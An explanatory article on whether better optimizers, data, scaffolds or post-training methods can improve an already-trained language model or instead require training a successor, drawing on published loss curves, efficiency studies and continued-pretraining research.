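# Applying algorithmic advances to an existing AI model versus retraining a successor

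## What an algorithmic advance can change in a model that is already trained

An algorithmic advance is a better method of building or running AI systems, as opposed to more or faster chips. Examples include a new rule for adjusting a neural network during training, a better way of choosing the training texts, a different network layout, or a program that lets a finished model use a web browser. Some advances improve models that already exist, while others lower the cost of making a model and have no effect until somebody makes one. The difference matters more now that AI systems do part of the research behind such advances. A long-running argument about how fast AI could improve itself depends in part on whether a system can use its own discoveries.

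### A better optimizer and the system that found it

Suppose an AI system working as a researcher discovers an optimizer that trains a language model to the same quality with a third of the computation. The discovery doesn't make the system itself any more capable, because an optimizer adjusts a model's weights only during training, and the system has already been trained.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and the largest language models have a trillion or more of them. A training run usually begins with random weights and repeats one step a great many times. The network processes some examples, a program measures the error, and the program then computes the gradient: for each weight, the direction of change that would reduce the error. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients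 into actual changes. In symbols,

new weights = old weights − η × u(gradients so far)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and u stands for the optimizer. Adam, for years the standard choice, scales the step separately for each weight. Its newer rival Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the step across the matrix's different directions.

The weights stay fixed after the last training step. The developer copies them, without the optimizer, to the machines that serve users. Replacing the rule u at that point changes only a training program that has already finished running. The threefold saving also comes from a run that used the new rule from its first step, while the old model took all its steps under the old rule. The system can record its discovery and explain it to users, but doing so does not change its weights.

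Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that Google was looking into models that would keep learning in everyday use after their training ended. Such a model could use a better optimizer for future updates, but this would not change the updates already made with the old one.

The overnight discovery is invented, but smaller versions of it exist. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes an agent that ran more than 40 experiments on variants of Muon, using a language model with 124 million weights. Its best variant improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 5% over Muon. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the optimizer's code while a different, much smaller model was training.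 On a model of Amharic text, this gave an error of 81.11 bits per sentence on held-out sentences, compared with 83.48 for the official recipe. Trying several learning rates without the agent did slightly better, at 80.89, and the agent reached 80.73 when it started from that tuned recipe. All of these gains went into the Amharic model's weights, and Claude Opus 5.5's own weights did not change.

### Stages of training and measures of efficiency

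Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. This produces a base model. Developers usually measure its quality by its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is its average error in predicting text it did not see in training. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers also put a scaffold around the finished weights, which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions without changing the weights.

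How much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training is partly a matter of opinion. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the field's many other techniques are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect any gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A base model's loss can therefore stay the same while the product built on it gets much better.

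The optimizer in the example has an efficiency multiplier of three, meaning it needs a third of the compute the old one needed to reach the same result. Researchers often convert this into effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. A developer can use the gain in two ways, both of which involve a new training run. If the old method took 90 days on a given cluster of chips, the developer can train an equally good model in 30 days, or train for the full 90 days and get a model that would have taken 270 days with the old method.

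A multiplier also varies with the material it is measured on and with scale. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding company Magic, reports an unusually large one. Magic's recipe matched the Chinese base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with roughly 50 times less compute, but the figure was 21 on held-out mathematics papers and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A threefold gain found on a small network overnight might therefore be larger or smaller on a frontier model, or vanish. Magic found that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones.

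*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate applies to training new models, so it does not mean that an existing model becomes six times more capable or efficient after a year.

### Where an advance acts

Whether an existing model can benefit depends on which part of the process the advance changes.

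| What the advance changes | Examples | What an existing model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Quantization, faster inference code | Nothing; it benefits at once |
| The scaffold | Tools, memory, prompts, teams of agents | Nothing; it benefits at once |
| Post-training | A new reinforcement-learning method, better fine-tuning examples | Some further training |
| The pretraining recipe | Optimizer, data, schedule | Further training for part of the gain, a successor for all of it |
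| The architecture | A new type of layer, a different network design | Usually a successor |

A successor is a new model that takes over the older one's role.

Advances in running a model leave its abilities roughly unchanged but make it cheaper or faster to use. Quantization, for instance, stores each weight with fewer digits, so chips have less data to move and multiply. These gains can matter a good deal if the model does research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that an AI that could do a month's worth of thinking each day might speed up later progress considerably, even if its thinking were no better.

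A new scaffold also takes effect as soon as someone installs it. Connecting a model to a browser, or having several copies check one another's work, can let it solve problems it would fail alone. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed such methods and some light fine-tuning. It measured their benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow for the same improvement. The one-time cost was always under a tenth of the cost of pretraining, and often under a thousandth.

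Post-training advances require changes to a model's weights, but they can start from existing weights. A developer that has kept its base model can apply the better method to it without paying for pretraining again. There is some evidence that the gains can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's published figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. The figures suggest how much post-training can add to a base model of a given quality, but they do not show one set of weights improving for three years. Models with similar scores can have different weights, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into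 units, with GPT-4o. That change may also have distorted the comparison.

The overnight optimizer is a change to the pretraining recipe, so an existing model is much less able to benefit from it. Muon, the obvious precedent, is about twice as compute-efficient as Adam in pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the large models that have benefited from it, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. In each case, the developer used Muon to pretrain a new model.

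Older models could in principle switch to Muon for their remaining training. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) tried this in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* with Llama 2-7B, an open model pretrained with Adam. Although Muon is the better optimizer for pretraining, the model solved 57.4% of a set of test problems after all its weights were fine-tuned on mathematics with Muon, compared with 61.7% with Adam. The researchers suggest that the two optimizers produce differently structured weights, so Muon's updates disturb some of what the model learned under Adam. Restricting the size of the updates removed most of the gap. An efficiency multiplier measured by training from random weights is therefore a poor guide to how much an already trained model will gain.

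An existing model can probably benefit more easily from new data than from a new optimizer, since it can train on the data directly. That could matter a lot, because Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent efficiency gains came from better data rather than better algorithms. However, continued training cannot recover the compute already used on poorer data.

Architecture is the hardest thing to change in a trained model, because a weight has meaning only at its place in a particular network. When the field moved from older designs to the transformer, developers could not simply transfer the old weights. They can partly work around this by enlarging a network, replacing some of its layers, or training a new model to imitate the old one. Each method keeps a different amount of what the original training produced.

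Advances often combine several of these kinds of change. Magic attributes its gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. An owner of DeepSeek V4 Pro who obtained the whole recipe could apply only some of those changes to the existing weights, and could not tell from the overall figure of 50 how much of the gain would remain.

### The dispute over self-improvement

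The idea that AI could improve itself is older than the methods now used to build AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good described a machine that designs better machines, while later writers put more weight on a system that changes itself. People have greatly improved their tools and institutions, but their brains are much as they were ten thousand years ago. On this view, an AI's way of thinking is not fixed like this, because its algorithms are software that it could rewrite, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

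Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave this view its best-known form in an essay of 1 December 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, his central claim was that a process that is good at developing other processes should either stall or take off ("flatline, or FOOM") once it is applied to itself. Steady progress at a human pace would be extremely unlikely. The same tradition includes a reservation about the kind of AI that exists today. According to *Recursive self-improvement*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, self-improvement would be harder for systems not designed for it, such as neural networks.

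A language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which come out of a long and expensive training run. A better training algorithm doesn't change the weights of a model that is already trained, and the objection from retraining starts from this fact. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses growth models to test whether having to train every new generation of AI from scratch would stop progress from accelerating, or at least delay it significantly. Its companion report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explains that progress could slow drastically if each generation can build a successor only somewhat better than itself and each successor needs lengthy training.

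Part of the disagreement is about the word "self". The philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system, and he draws attention to how long each cycle takes. *Lossy self-improvement*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, likewise includes models that improve themselves and models that "beget more models" in a single assumption. Someone interested only in the pace of AI progress can accept the broad usage, since a successor can continue the research. But the two cases are quite different for the system that found the optimizer, which becomes more capable if it improves its own files but helps make its replacement if it builds a new system.

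## Improving a finished base model through post-training and better use

The owner of a base model can get better results from it in many ways without paying for another pretraining run. One of these, further training, used to be cheap but often no longer is. OpenAI's published measurements of its base models give a rough idea of how much such methods can improve results.

### Gains without further training

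A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read a large share of the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Speculative decoding reduces the number of these reads. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. With a suitable acceptance rule, the text has exactly the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone. After the one-time cost of training the small model, each answer costs the developer less to produce.

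The owner can use the saving for longer reasoning or more attempts. Prompting works partly by making the model reason at greater length. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a model that writes out its reasoning step by step gets more computation before it answers and can use its intermediate results. Showing the model a few solved examples first also helps. Neither technique requires any computation in advance, but both lengthen the text the model must process at every use.

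Tools supply what the weights lack, such as exact arithmetic or yesterday's news. Early models needed fine-tuning before they could use a tool reliably, but current ones often need only a description of it in the prompt. A scaffold organises the whole job by splitting it into parts, storing notes, and passing work between copies of the model. Much of this is ordinary software, which an AI system can also write for itself. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, that web tasks finish 1.9 times as fast as with the previous product, and credits both an updated scaffold and the new model's efficiency.

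Sampling many answers and selecting one is the easiest of these methods to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% success rate on a question has an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts. The developer then has to identify a correct answer among them. A program can run tests on computer code or check every step of a formal proof. For other tasks, the developer has to rely on a majority vote or on a second model that rates the answers, and either may pick a wrong one. Each new question also requires another 100 attempts, which take about 100 times the computation of one.

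Developers can run a large number of agents on one model when a problem justifies it. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on a small collection of chosen texts, such as solved problems, good replies to users, and records of someone using a browser well. The developer pays for it once, and afterwards the model has the same number of weights and costs the same per token to run.

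Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't need good answers to copy. It needs problems for which a program can tell whether an answer is right. In a common version, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and a checker gives each attempt a score r, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training program then works out how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

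advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model more often does what tended to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working.

When reinforcement learning compares a group of attempts at a problem and all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the weights don't change. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and the rest are wasted. Reinforcement learning can therefore start only from problems the model already solves occasionally, and a better base model provides more of them.

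Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute for the feedback it provides. The model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens before a checker returns a single score, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token of an existing text.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator, a better prompt and a week of fine-tuning improve a model in such different ways that comparing them requires a common unit. Epoch AI's survey of December 2023, whose lead author was Tom Davidson, used the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

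1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p.
2. Add the technique and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would have reached p* without the technique.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

One of the survey's examples is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so a model without tools would have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's compute to do as well. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a larger model that had used only seven times its compute, so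 that comparison shows only that a model without tools would have needed more than seven times as much.

These estimates are lower bounds, but even they may be too high. The definition assumes efficiently trained models, and by later standards GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. A better-planned run could have matched it with less compute. The survey includes no original experiments and expresses little confidence in any single estimate, but it describes the estimates as informative when taken together.

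| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as high |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times as high |
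| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science texts | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, with human ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

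Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one, typically for under 1% of the original training cost. Several of the cheapest to set up were the most expensive to use, raising inference costs a hundredfold or more. Combining cleaned science texts with a majority vote over many answers was worth more than a 2,000-fold increase in training compute on two mathematics benchmarks.

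A compute-equivalent gain applies to the task it was measured on and shouldn't be read as a general multiplier. In the last row of the table, a gain of 3,900 at following instructions came with no gain on many other tests. Most of these techniques help with the kind of task they were made for, whereas extra pretraining usually helps with nearly everything. A compute-equivalent gain of 20 on arithmetic is therefore worth much less than a pretraining recipe that is 20 times as efficient.

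The survey's cost figures are out of date. Epoch AI cited an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so a technique that cost 1% of that would have cost about $500,000. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has since become a major expense. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for the post-training of its reasoning model R1, published in January 2025, which is about 5% of the 2.8 million or so used for the model it was built on. By the middle of that year, outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4 put the compute used for reinforcement learning close to that used for pretraining. At that ratio, a developer who reuses an old base model and repeats the rest of the training saves only about half the training cost.

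The price of running frontier models on benchmarks has also been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Meanwhile, the price of reaching any fixed level of performance has kept falling.

### Three years on similar base models

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that competitors would learn from them where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The measurements are log-perplexities on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training.

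Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the evaluator looks up the probability that it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for all N tokens of a text and averaging gives

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)

A perfect predictor would score zero. The table lists the values as 日本時事新聞 reported them from OpenAI's chart.

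| Date | Models | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
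| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | An internal model | 0.732 |

If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and only 41% for GPT-5.2, released 33 months after GPT-4. GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better than the models just before it, but the models that followed it in 2025 had weaker scores again.

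OpenAI's products kept improving during those 33 months. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were nearly identical, at 0.904 and 0.902, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical method that Epoch AI developed to put models and benchmarks on one scale, even when different models were tested on different benchmarks. The industry's best score has recently been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at the frontier.

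The best score on the index also grew faster while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning probably did not cause all of the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that within the same few months, developers began to use more compute at inference, did more reinforcement learning and had their models write out long reasoning.

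Similarly, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the index scores of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss, according to Kaplan's findings, as reported in the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more direct test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He measured the loss of the base model under each one and fitted an equation of the form

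index score = a + b × base-model loss + c × release date

The coefficient c measures how much better a newer model does than an older one whose base model predicts text equally well. The estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement seems achievable without any reduction in base-model loss. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. But c includes the effect of everything other than loss that changed over time, such as larger budgets for reinforcement learning, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

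OpenAI's chart puts some models, such as GPT-4.1 and o3, at the same point. Equal loss suggests a common base model but doesn't prove it. A model with slightly lower loss could also share the base, since a developer can train an old base model a little further. Outsiders have looked for other clues, for instance by testing how well each model answers questions about obscure facts from particular months. Some think GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's base with newer text added, while others think GPT-4.1 is the better match. Several suspect that GPT-5.2 had a new base.

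### The fall in loss in 2026

Log-perplexity fell by 0.127 in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about five times the fall in the previous 33 months. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of four to ten. Much of the fall before the break came from the large step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss fell by an average of only about 0.009 a year.

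New pretraining had clearly begun to contribute again, though it is hard to say how much it improved the products' capabilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, whose loss was 0.783, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. On a benchmark of computer use, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research together, so the difference between the two models doesn't show how much a better base model contributed.

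Pachocki has somewhat better evidence for his view that the base matters. OpenAI tests models internally on unsolved mathematical problems. 日本時事新聞 reports that major results began to appear one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects still more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't claim to know what they will be.

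However, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a break when the loss began to fall faster. In a research note of 5 December 2026, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how much the finished model gains from writing more tokens. Both raise benchmark scores. If OpenAI's progress up to 2025 came mostly from better use of tokens, and its progress in 2026 came more from better prediction, overall capability could have kept rising steadily even as the loss began to fall much faster. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

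### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation, with some evidence mostly from the latest models, is that AI had started to speed up the research. Pachocki wrote in a footnote that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of those models, but he attributed most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in compute. A separate OpenAI report gives a similar impression. For GPT-6 Astra, every idea that the pretraining staff named as important had come from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the staff had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and some researchers credited Codex with a key insight, according to 日本時事新聞. By then the loss had been falling fast for months, so AI's ideas can't have started the acceleration, although AI may have helped earlier in less visible ways, such as writing code and running experiments.

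gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, thinks that the null hypothesis should be a backlog. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years while its researchers went on finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run or several overlapping ones. No acceleration of research is necessary to explain the curve, only two years of ordinary human progress that reached the products together.

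The backlog account agrees well with Pachocki's footnote and fits the kind of advance involved. Improvements in the pretraining recipe have to wait for the next base model, so they pile up if a company goes two years without a successful one. A sudden fall in loss may then reflect when the company trained its models more than how quickly its researchers had ideas.

Third, the measurement may partly explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz reports that Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. The new tokenizer that came with GPT-4o may also have affected the curve, because log-perplexity is an average per token and so depends on token length. If a model's errors on a file add up to 904 units over 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.904 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, equally good predictions average 0.952. If OpenAI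 did not correct for this, the change of tokenizer could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless the company changed its tokenizer again.

Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov checked this for open-weight models by measuring their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, after adjusting for tokenizers. The three sets of scores agreed closely, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's particular files, but Mowshowitz doubts that the pattern is an artefact, and five successive releases would be unlikely to move in the same direction by chance.

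Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, helps a little in choosing between these explanations. According to METR's reading in Techkoll, it also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less distinctly than OpenAI's. Part of the contrast may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat while Anthropic's kept falling. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

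The cause of Anthropic's faster gains in capability scores is also disputed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated the scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its coding agents were too weak to have caused this, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have been later to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, its acceleration was a gain from post-training that other developers had already had, and there would be less reason to expect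 another doubling.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

How long a developer can keep improving one base model depends on what reinforcement learning does to it. On one view, reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply it. If this view is right, a fixed base model would have a ceiling, and progress would slow as post-training approached it.

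Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this view in 2025. They gave the same problems to base models and to versions of those models trained further with reinforcement learning, allowed each up to hundreds of attempts per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given very many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing lines of reasoning more likely while reducing the variety of approaches the model would try.

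With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 tries. The team read some of the solutions and found sound reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain the whole result.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion later that year, after training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The tuned model solved some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from, and a plausible explanation is that practice on easier problems may let a model start solving some that it never could before, and then learn from those. The experiment is weak evidence about the largest systems, because its model had only 1.5 billion weights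 and had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

OpenAI's flat loss curve doesn't show whether reinforcement learning drew out old abilities or created new ones, because the company measured its base models before that training. A finding from Epoch AI is slightly more informative. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from that training would be less general than those from a better base model, whether or not they count as new abilities.

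The distinction matters much less in practice for long tasks. If a job has 200 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 28,000. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed in about one in seven. Strictly speaking, the original model could already do the job, since a correct run was among its possible outputs. But getting one would have taken too many attempts to be practical, and without an automatic checker, nobody could have picked it out from the thousands of failures.

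## Continuing to train existing weights with a better method

Post-training builds on a base model without repeating pretraining. A developer with new data or a better optimizer can also resume pretraining from the existing weights, which researchers call continued or continual pretraining. This is a warm start, a training run that begins from existing weights instead of random ones. Continued pretraining takes relatively little compute and is a fairly reliable way to add new text to a model. There is less evidence on whether a better training method helps an old model, and some of it is discouraging for models that have already trained for a long time.

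### How continued pretraining works

Leaving the old training program running for longer would achieve little, because the learning rate is very low by the end of a run. It rises to a peak at the beginning, typically within the first 0.5% of steps, and then falls, often along a cosine curve:

learning rate at step t = low + ½ × (peak − low) × (1 + cos(πt / T))

Here T is the planned number of steps, and the low value is usually about a tenth of the peak. Large updates early in training let the network change a lot, and smaller ones at the end let it settle. Training ends at the low value, so a finished model would learn new material slowly if training resumed there.

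An early study, *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), looked at raising the rate again, or "re-warming" the model. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, developed this into a full recipe:

1. Load the weights of the base model. A new optimizer has to start without the running averages of past gradients that the old one had built up.
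2. Raise the learning rate over a short warm-up to somewhere near its old peak.
3. Train on the new data, mixed with a portion of the old data. Researchers call this portion replay.
4. Lower the learning rate again to its old minimum.

Afterwards the developer normally has to repeat the post-training, which was an adjustment to the old base weights.

A higher second peak in the learning rate helps the model learn the new material but makes it forget more of the old. Replay limits the forgetting, although it leaves less room for new text. Ibrahim and colleagues kept total compute fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. They used 5% replay when moving a model from one English web corpus to another and 25% when moving it from English to German, and found that even small amounts helped a good deal.

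A developer that kept a copy of the weights from before the final drop in the learning rate can continue training from there and avoid most of the disruption. DeepSeek did this when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on another 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose schedules that keep the rate high and constant indefinitely and lower it only to produce a finished model. Someone who has only downloaded the finished weights of an open model can't do either and has to re-warm the learning rate.

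### What it saves

Ibrahim and colleagues compared their recipe with retraining from scratch on the old and new data together. With the two English corpora, the continued models matched the retrained ones in loss and average benchmark score at both 405 million and 10 billion weights. The smaller model also did about as well as its retrained counterpart after the harder switch to German data.

The compute saved by continuing to train depends on how much old data there is. If the old and new corpora are equally large, retraining on both takes twice as much compute as continuing on the new one. If the model has already trained on ten corpora of that size, retraining takes eleven times as much.

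*TiC-LM* (2025) found a similar result over a longer series of updates. Its benchmark trains a model on 114 successive snapshots of the web, one at a time. More than 150 experiments tested different learning-rate schedules, amounts of replay and ways of protecting old knowledge. The best combination nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, and it took 2.6 times less compute in total.

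These studies examine how to keep a model up to date with an unchanged training method. The retrained model is the standard for judging the continued one, and Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. A developer who has found a better method faces a different comparison, because the retrained model would benefit from that method from its first step.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows what continuing would have to achieve. It is an illustration and not an established law. Set the compute of the old run at 1, and let

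- f be the compute available for new training,
- m be the efficiency multiplier of the new method,
- q be the share of the new method's benefit that the old weights can absorb.

The developer has already paid for the old run, and its value stays in the weights. Continuing therefore gives an effective compute of 1 + qfm, while a successor trained from scratch with the new method gives fm. Continuing wins if

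1 + qfm > fm, or q > 1 − 1/(fm)

For the optimizer in the opening example, m = 3. If the developer has as much compute for new training as the original run used, then f = 1 and fm = 3, and continuing is better only if the old weights get more than 67% of the benefit (q > 0.67). If the developer has a little over three times the original compute, fm is about 10, and q has to be above 0.9.

| fm (effective compute from scratch) | q needed for continuing to win | Continuing with q = 1 | Continuing with q = 0.5 |
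|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11 | 6 |

A developer planning a big jump in effective compute, and so a large fm, has little to gain from the old weights and quite a lot to lose. At fm = 10, continuing can do at most 10% better than a fresh start, because the old run adds little to the new one. If q turns out to be 0.5, continuing does 40% worse. When fm is below 1, continuing is better whatever q is, because the new run alone would not match the old model's performance.

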